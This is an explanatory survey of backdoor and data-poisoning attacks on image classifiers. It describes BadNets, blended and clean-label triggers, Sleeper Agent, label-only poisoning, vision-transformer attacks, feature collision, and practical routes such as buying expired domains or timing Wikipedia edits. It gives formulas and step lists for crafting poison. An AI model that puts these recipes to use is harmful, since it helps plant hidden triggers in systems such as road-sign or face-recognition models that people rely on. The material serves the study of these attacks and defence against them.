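# Backdoor injection attacks on image classifiers: poisoning a model trained from scratch and poisoning a pretrained model

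## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and at what points can it be planted?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a learned rule that assigns an attacker's chosen label to any image containing a certain pattern, without changing how other images are classified. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early example, a network that classifies American road signs normally but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a particular sticker on it. A self-driving car that relied on this network might drive through the junction without stopping.

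The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports tests of three stickers, each roughly the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. On signs without a sticker, the yellow-square network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so an owner who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect it. The bomb backdoor was easier to detect, because that network's average accuracy was 87.1% and its accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with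 95% confidence.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and puts out a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training means finding weights that give the right labels on a set of labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from those labels, and the training program brings the loss down in small steps. At each step it draws a small group of images, called a mini-batch, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss on that group, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, write the step as

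θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β ∇L(Sₜ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the current weights, Sₜ for the batch, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and β for the length of the step. In ordinary training the program shuffles the dataset and goes through it many times. One full pass is an epoch.

The formula is the same wherever a batch came from. A picture of a stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit", changes the weights by the same rule as a correctly labeled picture. Every attack that works through data relies on this.

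Training from scratch starts from random weights and can take weeks on many processors for a large network. Many developers therefore start with a pretrained model, which someone has already trained on other data, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own, usually smaller, dataset. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that a few hours of fine-tuning on a single graphics processor can be enough, because the early layers of an image network detect edges and shapes that are useful for almost any visual task.

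Fine-tuning covers two different procedures. A developer can freeze the pretrained layers, use them as a fixed feature extractor, and train only the last layer. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use "fine-tuning" in this sense in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. Or the developer can update every weight, as Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) assume when they describe updating an existing model in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*. Some cases fall in between, such as a *BadNets* experiment that keeps the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrains the three layers above them.

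If the features are frozen, poisoned samples can change only the last layer, and anything an attacker has already built into the earlier layers stays there. When all the weights are trained, poisoned samples can also change the features, but clean data can gradually remove what the attacker planted. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack on pretrained image encoders, criticises some earlier attacks for relying on the victim to freeze part of the model, and treats full fine-tuning as more realistic.

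In continual learning, a developer trains one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to preserve what it learned before, because a network trained on new tasks tends to forget the old ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) treats this as a separate setting for backdoors because the weights keep changing.

### The vocabulary of the attack

The trigger is the pattern that activates the backdoor. It can be a patch over a few pixels, a second image blended into the original, or a faint change spread over the whole image. Some triggers are ordinary objects, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. The source class is the class whose images the attacker wants misclassified, and the target label is the label the attacker wants the model to give them. In the example above, the source class is stop sign and the target label is speed limit. Many attacks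 have no source class and make the model assign the target label to every image that contains the trigger.

Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the formulas:

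clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Here f is the classifier, x a test image, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the target label. As written, the second formula also counts images whose true label is already t. With ten equally common classes, a network that had no backdoor and made no errors would therefore score 10%. Figures measured only on the source class, such as the 90.3% for stop signs, exclude these images.

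The injection rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which training set it refers to. A hundred poisoned images make up 10% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 images but only 0.01% of a pretraining set of a million.

Poisoned samples often carry a false label, which a human checker may catch. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image appears correctly labelled, and the attacker subtly changes the pixels instead. This suits cases where someone else labels the images. According to a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute, clean-label backdoors are the more realistic threat but typically need more poisoned samples.

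Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model. A black-box attacker, who does not, can still collect similar images, train a surrogate model on them, and craft the poison against the surrogate, hoping that it also works on the victim's model. Liao and colleagues add intermediate cases in which the attacker knows the training data or the model's architecture but not both.

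### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network misclassifies it. The adversarial attacker doesn't need to interfere with training. Gu and colleagues cite work by Evtimov and others on stickers that make an honestly trained network misread a stop sign. The two attacks might look the same on the road, but Evtimov's stickers had to exploit weaknesses the network already had, which restricts their design, while a backdoor attacker can choose any sticker and arrange for the network to learn it.

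The attack most similar to a backdoor is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on many different images. Guo and colleagues write that a backdoor differs in requiring changes to both the model and the input, but offers more flexibility in return. A backdoor attack requires control of the test data because someone has to add the trigger to the input, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. It doesn't always require control of the training data, since NIST acknowledges that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering the training code. The same NIST document is therefore slightly too strong in calling backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

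Other poisoning attacks also work at training time but have different aims. Availability poisoning tries to make the model perform badly on everything. The owner usually notices the fall in accuracy, and Cinà and colleagues point out that the attack makes no sense for a dishonest contractor whose customer will test the finished model. In one exception, Pang and colleagues first trained a network on subtly altered batches for two epochs, during which accuracy stayed within a normal range. One further update then cut its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They call the last batch a "trigger batch", but it is a batch of training data and is unrelated to a trigger in an image.

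Targeted poisoning attacks a few test images chosen in advance and needs no trigger. Papers on it often use "target" for the image under attack, whereas a backdoor's target label is the wrong label that the classifier assigns to images containing the trigger.

### Three questions that sort the routes

An attacker's options depend on how the victim obtains a model, mainly on whether training starts from random or pretrained weights, whether the data is a fixed set or a stream, and who runs the training.

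A network trained from random weights learns the true classes and the backdoor at the same time. A pretrained model already classifies well, or at least has useful features, so poisoning has to add the backdoor to what the model has already learned.

With a fixed dataset, the attacker must place all the poison before training begins and cannot control the order of the poisoned samples, because the training program shuffles the data. A data stream gives the attacker more control. If a service keeps updating its model on newly captured images, an attacker who can follow the model's state may adapt each batch to it. Liao and colleagues note that the attacker can start injecting a few steps before the backdoor is needed and continue for as long as it is useful. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, explain that changing one example affects all later weights,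 so the same number of altered examples can do more harm at some points in the stream than at others. Their experiments covered simple linear classifiers and attacks on accuracy, so their reasoning is more likely than their results to apply to backdoors in deep networks.

Papers differ in how much they assume an online attacker knows. Wang and Chaudhuri assume the attacker sees the entire stream in advance, and they distinguish "semi-online" attacks, which target only the final model, from "fully-online" attacks, which target the model at every step. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses the same two names, but its fully-online attacker knows only the data seen so far and can insert poison only at fixed positions, which is closer to what an outsider could do.

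When training data arrives as a stream, the injection rate depends on the period over which it is measured. Pang and colleagues trained their network on clean images for 40 epochs and then poisoned every image for two more. The injection rate was 100% during those two epochs, but only 2/42, or about 4.76%, over the whole of training. In a fixed dataset with 10% poison, the rate is 10% in every epoch.

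What the attacker can do depends mostly on who runs the training. If the victim runs it, an attacker who controls only the data has to leave the rest to the victim's training program. If an outside contractor runs it, the contractor can alter the data, the settings or the weights themselves. The one remaining constraint, which Gu and colleagues state formally, is that the customer accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold a*. The stop-sign network is an example of outsourced training, because the imagined attacker ran the whole training, even though the attack used poisoned data. Guo and colleagues also describe mixed cases, in which one attacker slips malicious code into a public software library without touching the victim's data, and another controls the training of a single task in a longer sequence.

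Four routes on this grid are of most interest for image classifiers.

| Route | Starting weights | Data | Who runs the training | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline poisoning from scratch | Random | Fixed set | Victim | Places samples in the training set before the run |
| Offline poisoning of a fine-tuning set | Pretrained | Fixed set | Victim | Places samples in the set for fine-tuning before the run |
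| Online poisoning | Those of a trained model | Stream | Victim | Places samples in new data as they arrive |
| Checkpoint tampering | Pretrained, with the backdoor already inside | The victim's own, possibly all clean | Attacker first, then the victim | Alters a pretrained model and passes it on |

One route can also lead to another. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on models that learn from pairs of images and captions, considers two ways to backdoor a pretrained model. The attacker may control the pretraining and publish the resulting model, which amounts to checkpoint tampering. Or the attacker may only plant poisoned pairs in public data and wait for an honest developer to train on them. The developer then suffers offline poisoning and unknowingly releases a backdoored model to everyone downstream. Such a model can reach many people. Guo and colleagues cite more than 600 million downloads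 from the model repository Hugging Face in August 2023 alone.

### Two meanings of "offline"

The literature uses "offline" in two senses. One, used by Wang and Chaudhuri and by Pang and colleagues, describes the data. An offline learner trains on a fixed dataset, while an online learner trains on a stream. In this sense, offline poisoning means that the attacker poisons a fixed dataset before the victim starts training, whether training starts from random or pretrained weights. Online poisoning means that the attacker poisons new data while the victim updates a trained model.

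Liao and colleagues instead separate injection before training, where a new model learns from scratch, from injection during updating, where a pretrained model already exists. In the second case, an attacker can either "pollute a publicly available pre-trained model offline" or add samples to newly collected data for online training. Their "offline" attacker tampers with a model checkpoint away from the victim and then passes it on, which requires control of a model that the victim will later download. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset does not need that control, so "offline" success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly.

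## How does poisoned data plant a backdoor when a model is trained from scratch?

An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset changes what the victim's training program minimises. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, a paper on backdoors in vision transformers, write the aim of a typical backdoor attack as a sum of two losses. In slightly simpler notation, training looks for the weights that minimise

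Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned images

where L is the loss on one image and, as before, T adds the trigger and t is the target label. The victim's program works through all the images in one shuffled list and lowers the total. Dividing by the number of images gives

average loss = (1 − ρ) × average clean loss + ρ × average poisoned loss

where ρ is the injection rate. At a rate of 1% the second term might look too small to matter. It matters because each poisoned image can have a very large loss.

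### Why the network learns the trigger

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images, of which 500 carry a small patch and the false label "bird", and the network already recognises ordinary images well, with an average loss of 0.01. A patched photograph of a truck still looks like a truck, so the network might give "bird" a probability of 0.001. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the stated label, here 6.9. The 49,500 clean images then add 495 to the total loss and the 500 poisoned ones add 3,454, so 1% of the images cause 87% of the loss.

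Let a feature d(x) equal 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise, and let the network add w·d(x) to its score for "bird". On clean images d(x) is 0, so w has no effect and the clean loss stays at 495. On patched images, w multiplies the odds of "bird" by eʷ. With w = 14, the probability of "bird" rises from 0.001 to more than 0.999, and the total loss on the 500 poisoned images falls below 1.

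Gradient descent finds this solution easily. On a patched image, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of "bird", and on a clean image it is zero. Every poisoned image therefore increases w, and no clean image reduces it. Memorising the 500 pictures one by one would be a worse solution, as would weakening the features that identify trucks, which would raise the loss on thousands of clean trucks.

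The example is simplified, since a network trained from scratch learns the patch detector and the ordinary features at the same time. It also assumes the pattern is rare in clean images. Gu and colleagues checked this for their handwritten digits by confirming that the corner where they put the trigger was always dark in the original images.

Gu and colleagues also looked inside their networks for the parts that detect the trigger. In the digit classifier, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The stop-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may need several layers to detect the sticker.

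### BadNets: a patch and a false label

In *BadNets*, the attacker picks training images at random, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and puts the copies in the training set with a false label. The originals stay in the set, so the network trains on two versions of each chosen image that differ only in the trigger and the label.

Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using either one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 combinations of source and target digit. The network failed to give the target label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits, and its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, which worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

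As with the stop signs, the attacker ran the training as well as poisoning the data, so these experiments don't quite show that poisoned data alone is enough to plant a backdoor. In some cases the team had to change the step size and the mini-batch size to get the training error to converge. They also made little attempt to find the smallest share of poisoned digits that would work, and the lowest they report is 10%.

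In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack by changing only the training data. They trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to make the attack very effective, far fewer than the 500 in the example above.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model, but must be able to add images with false labels to the training set. Those false labels can expose the attack. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. When they inspected the 300 images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones. Someone who finds 20 trucks and frogs labelled "bird", all with the same pattern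 in the corner, can easily search for the rest.

### Blended patterns, with no knowledge of the model or the data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor any of the clean training data and can add only a small number of samples. Their example is an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face recognition system at a company's doors. The insider wants the system to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for an employee who has access to most rooms.

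The tests used around 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and a face recognition network called DeepID, trained from scratch. A prediction counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, which is a somewhat stricter standard for success than most.

One of their methods blends a second picture into the whole image:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here k is the pattern and α is the blend ratio. If a pixel has brightness 100 and the matching pattern pixel has brightness 250, a ratio of 0.02 gives 103, a change nobody would notice, and a ratio of 0.2 gives 130. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training images, because a person might look at them, and a higher ratio later to activate the backdoor.

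With 115 poisoned images and a Hello Kitty cartoon blended in at 2%, the attack succeeded on 83% of test faces when they contained the cartoon at 20%, but on only 37% when they contained it at 10%. A picture of random noise needed higher ratios. With 115 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when the noise was blended in at 20% in training and 50% in the test images. However, the noise is hard to see at 20%, while the cartoon shows up like a watermark.

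Another method pastes glasses onto the face in each poisoned image, so that a person can later reproduce the trigger by wearing a real pair. Medium-sized purple sunglasses needed only 57 poisoned images for a success rate of around 90%. The paper's headline figure of "around 50" samples refers to these glasses, and blending a pattern over the whole image took about twice as many. The 57 images are roughly 0.01% of the dataset. However, the training program drew only 115,470 images per epoch to balance the classes, and 57 is about 0.05% of that number.

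The choice of pattern could matter more than the number of samples. When the team blended the glasses into the training images at 20% strength and used them at full strength in the test, 57 samples with the purple sunglasses gave an attack success rate above 90%. Large black-framed glasses gave only 7.25%, probably because sunglasses cover more of the face and so change more pixels. With 577 samples, every pair of glasses they tried exceeded 90%, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed above 97%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model.

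Real glasses were less dependable. Five people wore them and were photographed from five angles. For each person, the team poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four and some digitally edited faces. With sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% after 40 poisoned samples, but the other three stayed below 100% even after 200.

Chen and colleagues also describe an attack that needs far fewer poisoned images. The attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of a single face photograph under someone else's name. This succeeded in all ten trials, but it only works for that photograph and close variations of it, so it is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor that anyone can activate by putting on a pair of glasses.

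### Clean labels and misleading features

All these attacks use false labels. Turner and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of patching only images that already belong to the target class, such as real birds labelled "bird", but it mostly failed. Even when they patched 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

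The attack fails because a patched bird still looks like a bird, so the network already labels it correctly and its loss is close to zero. In the earlier example, p is close to 1, so the derivative −(1 − p) is close to 0 and w barely changes. The attacker has to make the bird hard for the network to recognise while a human checker can still see that it is a bird.

Turner and colleagues do this in three steps:

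1. Choose some images from the target class.
2. Change their pixels slightly so that their features mislead a classifier.
3. Add the trigger and keep the correct label.

They tested two ways of carrying out the second step. One uses a generative model, a network that produces images from lists of numbers, to move each picture a fifth of the way towards a picture from another class. The other borrows from adversarial examples. The attacker takes a separately trained model with weights θ and looks for

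x_adv = the image x′ that maximises L(x′, y; θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This is the image within distance ε of the original that the separate model is least likely to label correctly. Turner and colleagues settled on ε = 300 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would shift each by about 5. Every image they inspected at this setting still matched its label.

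The adversarial version worked better than the generative one. With 75 poisoned images, it passed 50% success for half of the target classes. This is probably because the adversarial images contain strong features that point to the wrong class, so the network has to learn a link between trigger and label that is strong enough to outweigh them. Images from the generative model tend to be blurry, so the network can fit them with a weak link, which later fails on a sharp photograph of something else. An experiment that added random noise to the images instead gave some support for this explanation. A little noise usually helped the attack, but a lot ruined it.

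During training, the loss on poisoned images with the trigger patch was about as low as on clean images and often lower. When the patch was removed from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network was relying on the patch and had not learned to recognise the altered birds. When all 5,000 images of the target class were poisoned, the network got ordinary images of that class wrong, because it had learned to assign the label only when the patch was there.

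Many training programs randomly flip and crop images to add variety, which can move a corner patch or cut it off. This made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but when the team put the pattern in all four corners, random flips and crops raised the success rate. The team then made the pattern much fainter in the training images. The attack generally worked with at least 300 poisoned images, and wherever it succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%.

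Turner and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training method and can obtain similar data. When they tested a weaker attacker, who used a different architecture and dataset to compute the changes to the images, the attack still worked, but less well. Its success also depends on how far the attacker may alter the pixels. In a later comparison with a tighter limit, its success rate was below 5%.

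### Sleeper Agent: no trigger in the training data

The clean-label attack still puts the trigger into the training images, where someone may notice it. Earlier hidden-trigger attacks avoided this by giving poisoned images features similar to those of images with the trigger, but that worked only on pretrained models. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) describe their attack as the first hidden-trigger attack that works on networks trained from scratch. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels of training images from the target class, without adding a patch or a false label. The trained network still misclassifies images from the source class when they carry the attacker's patch.

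Finding the right changes directly would take an enormous amount of computation, because for every candidate set the attacker would have to work out how the whole training run would end and how the finished network would respond to the patch. Souri and colleagues instead solve a problem about single training steps.

Let g_adv be the gradient of the loss that the attacker would like to reduce, which is the loss on patched source images labelled with the target class. Let g be the gradient that the poisoned images produce under their correct labels. A training step of length β along the poisoned gradient changes the attacker's loss approximately as follows:

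L_adv(θ − βg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − β (g · g_adv)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the poisoned images also teaches the network to obey a patch that it has never encountered. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels to minimise

A = 1 − (g · g_adv) / (‖g‖ ‖g_adv‖)

which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on clean data. The attacker then selects the target-class images that produce the largest gradients, since these influence training most, and adjusts them over 250 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. At regular intervals, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the partly finished poison, because the victim's network will also learn from poisoned data and its gradients will differ from a clean model's.

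On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a surrogate of the same architecture as the victim's network, the attack's average success rate was 85% for a ResNet-18 and between 73% and 75% for two other architectures. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 92.2% with poison and 92.3% without. The success rate fell to 72% with 250 poisoned images, 50% with 100 and 25% with 50. Without the careful selection and the retraining, it was only 34% with 500 images.

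The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, but the attack succeeds less often without that knowledge. Poison made using a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on average against other architectures. Using several surrogate models of different types, none of them matching the victim's, raised the average to 54%.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Souri and colleagues changed 0.05% of the training images, and the attack succeeded 44% of the time on one architecture and 41% on another. Accuracy on clean images dropped by about two and three percentage points respectively, which made the attack easier to notice than on CIFAR-10. The researchers also warn that success varies widely between pairs of classes, from almost total to very little. Some objects fill so much of the picture that a small patch can't override them.

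### Changing only the labels

An attacker, such as a dishonest annotator, may also control the labels but not the images. The simplest attack then uses a pattern that some images already contain as the trigger. An annotator who labels every face with sunglasses as the same employee creates the same objective as before, without having to add the trigger.

This is difficult because the annotator usually labels only part of the data. If other people correctly label the remaining faces with sunglasses, relying on the sunglasses feature lowers the loss on the falsely labelled faces but raises it on the correctly labelled ones.

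Jha, Hayase and Oh showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) that an attacker who changes only labels can also plant a trigger that appears in none of the training images. They trained networks on conventionally poisoned data, with patches and false labels, and recorded how the weights changed. They then searched for false labels on clean images that would move the weights along a similar path. Changing 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels (2%) gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Someone who checks the labels can still find the poisoned images, since all of them are mislabeled, but not by looking for patches or altered pixels.

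The attacks therefore ask for different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | Result with a network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, as repeated by Turner and colleagues | Images and labels | Nothing about the model | Very effective with about 75 of 50,000 images |
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | Images and labels | Neither the model nor the clean data | About 90% with 57 samples added to a set of about 600,000 |
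| Turner and colleagues, clean-label | Pixels of target-class images, including a visible or faint trigger | Similar data; knowledge of the architecture helps | Over 50% for half of the target classes with 75 of 50,000 images |
| Souri and colleagues | Pixels of target-class images, with no trigger | Training data for a surrogate; knowledge of the architecture helps | 85% with 500 of 50,000 images |
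| Jha, Hayase and Oh | Labels only | The training images, to compute the false labels | 99.4% with 1,000 of 50,000 labels |

The success rates are not strictly comparable, because Souri and colleagues measure theirs on a single source class, while the others use images from many classes. Still, the two attacks that leave no trigger in the training images used several times as many samples as *BadNets* needed on the same dataset.

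### Vision transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and use a mechanism called attention to weigh how each tile relates to the others. This changes how much a trigger's position matters. When Liu and colleagues moved a trigger by a few pixels in images given to a small convolutional network, its success rate fell sharply, and the average over all positions was around 10%, about chance level for ten classes. In a vision transformer, a patch that had replaced the centre tile during training worked on average 99.3% of the time across all 196 tile positions.

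*PASTA* builds on this effect. Its trigger is faint, works in almost any tile, and receives little of the model's attention, which makes it harder to find with tools that show which parts of an image the model relies on. Its success rate is 99.1%, averaged over all tile positions and four datasets. Accuracy on clean images falls only from 98.1% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10, but from 77.3% to 73.4% on ImageNet.

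However, *PASTA* assumes a dishonest model provider who controls the architecture, the weights and the entire training run, not just the data. The training alternates between improving the trigger and improving the model, and its loss includes an extra term that keeps attention away from the trigger. A victim's own training program would not include that term. The experiments also start from pretrained transformers, so *PASTA* is closer to checkpoint tampering than to offline poisoning from scratch.

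Liu and colleagues also ran the plain *BadNets* attack for comparison. Its results are more relevant to an attacker who controls only data, because it doesn't need a special loss. With the trigger in its usual place, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. It was also easier to notice, because clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet. Although these models were pretrained too, the results make it likely that a transformer trained from scratch would also learn a patch from poisoned data, but they don't show how many poisoned samples it would need.

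### Getting the poison into the dataset

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can get samples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this in practice.

The first attack exploits how large image datasets are distributed. Collections such as LAION-400M, with around 400 million entries, are too large and legally awkward to hand out as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every user downloads the images separately. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user receive different versions of the data.

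At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is around 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of celebrity faces. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it was released in August 2022, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

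The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains, so the team measured how often that happens. They bought six expired domains per dataset and recorded the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an existing attack of this kind and found none.

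A buyer of expired domains controls the images but not the captions, the reverse of the dishonest annotator. The buyer can still get patched trucks labelled "bird" by finding expired addresses whose captions mention birds and putting images of patched trucks there.

Carlini and colleagues tested a similar idea on a local copy of LAION-400M, using a model that learns from images and captions. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. This targeted poisoning used no trigger, so the result shows that being able to replace images in the dataset is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't measure how well a backdoor would work.

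The second way targets datasets built from periodic copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random time will usually fail. But Wikipedia published its copies on a fixed schedule and processed the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a harmful edit just before then, and the copy would preserve it even if an editor removed it soon afterwards.

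"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing them just before a snapshot was taken, although limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep the real figure lower. The researchers made no edits. The danger is greater for language models, which train on the text, than for image classifiers, but some image datasets take many of their images from Wikipedia articles.

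Attackers may also be able to plant a backdoor through synthetic data. Some developers enlarge their training sets with images from a generative model, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on this practice. It plants the trigger in the internal representation that the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture, rather than in the finished pixels. An attacker would need some control over how the images are generated, but would not have to break into the developer's original dataset.

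After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had recorded. When a user turns this option on, the program rejects any image that an attacker has swapped.

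Checking hashes also makes the user reject many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A hash that ignores small changes would keep these images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it. Users therefore have a reason to skip the check. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include image hashes.

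Carlini and colleagues recommended copying Wikipedia articles in a random order or holding each copy back until trusted editors had time to correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they changed the procedure.

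## How do poisoned samples plant a backdoor when a pretrained model is updated?

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model may need only a few hundred or a few thousand images, so even a small number of poisoned samples can make up a noticeable share of the training data. The attacker may also know much more about the network than if it were trained from scratch, because many developers start from the same few public models, and anyone can download one and compute how it responds to a given image. The victim still runs the training, and the attacker supplies only samples, which go into either a fixed fine-tuning set or a stream of new data.

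### Feature collision

Let φ(x) be the features of an image x, which are the list of numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. The last layer is a linear classifier on these features. If the victim freezes all the earlier layers, φ doesn't change during fine-tuning, so two images that start with the same features will get the same label from the fine-tuned model, however different they look to a person.

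Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built an attack on this. The attacker picks one test image c to be misclassified and a base image b from the class whose label c should receive. The attacker then computes

p = the image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(c)‖² + λ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of p towards those of c, the second keeps its pixels close to those of b, and λ sets the balance between them. The search starts from b and alternates between a step that lowers the first term and a step that moves p back towards b. If c is a fish and b is a dog, p looks like a dog and an honest annotator will label it "dog", but its features are close to those of c. When the victim trains the last layer to label p correctly, the model also learns to label c as "dog".

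Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each and a single poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test image, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

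The task was easy for the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image perfectly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not possible in general.

This is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, because the attack works only on c. It assumes that the attacker knows the network and its weights but none of the victim's training data, which is less knowledge than many attacks assume.

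### The hidden-trigger backdoor

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor by replacing the single test image with source images that carry a trigger. For a source image s and an image b from the target class, the attacker computes

z = the image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(T(s))‖², with no pixel value more than ε away from b

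where T pastes the trigger patch onto s, and ε is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The poisoned image z looks like a member of the target class, has the correct label and contains no patch, but its features are close to those of a patched source image.

A single poisoned image made this way would probably work only for one source image with the patch in one position. Saha and colleagues therefore optimise many together:

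1. Start with K images from the target class.
2. Draw K source images at random and paste the patch on each in a random position.
3. Pair each poisoned image with a patched image that has similar features, using each patched image once.
4. Move every poisoned image a small step towards its partner's features, keeping within the limit ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new source images.

Making 100 poisoned images took about five minutes on one graphics card.

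A network with only two features shows what happens to the last layer:

| Images | Features (x₁, x₂) | Label in the fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source images | near (2, 0) | Source class |
| Ordinary target-class images | near (0, 2) | Target label |
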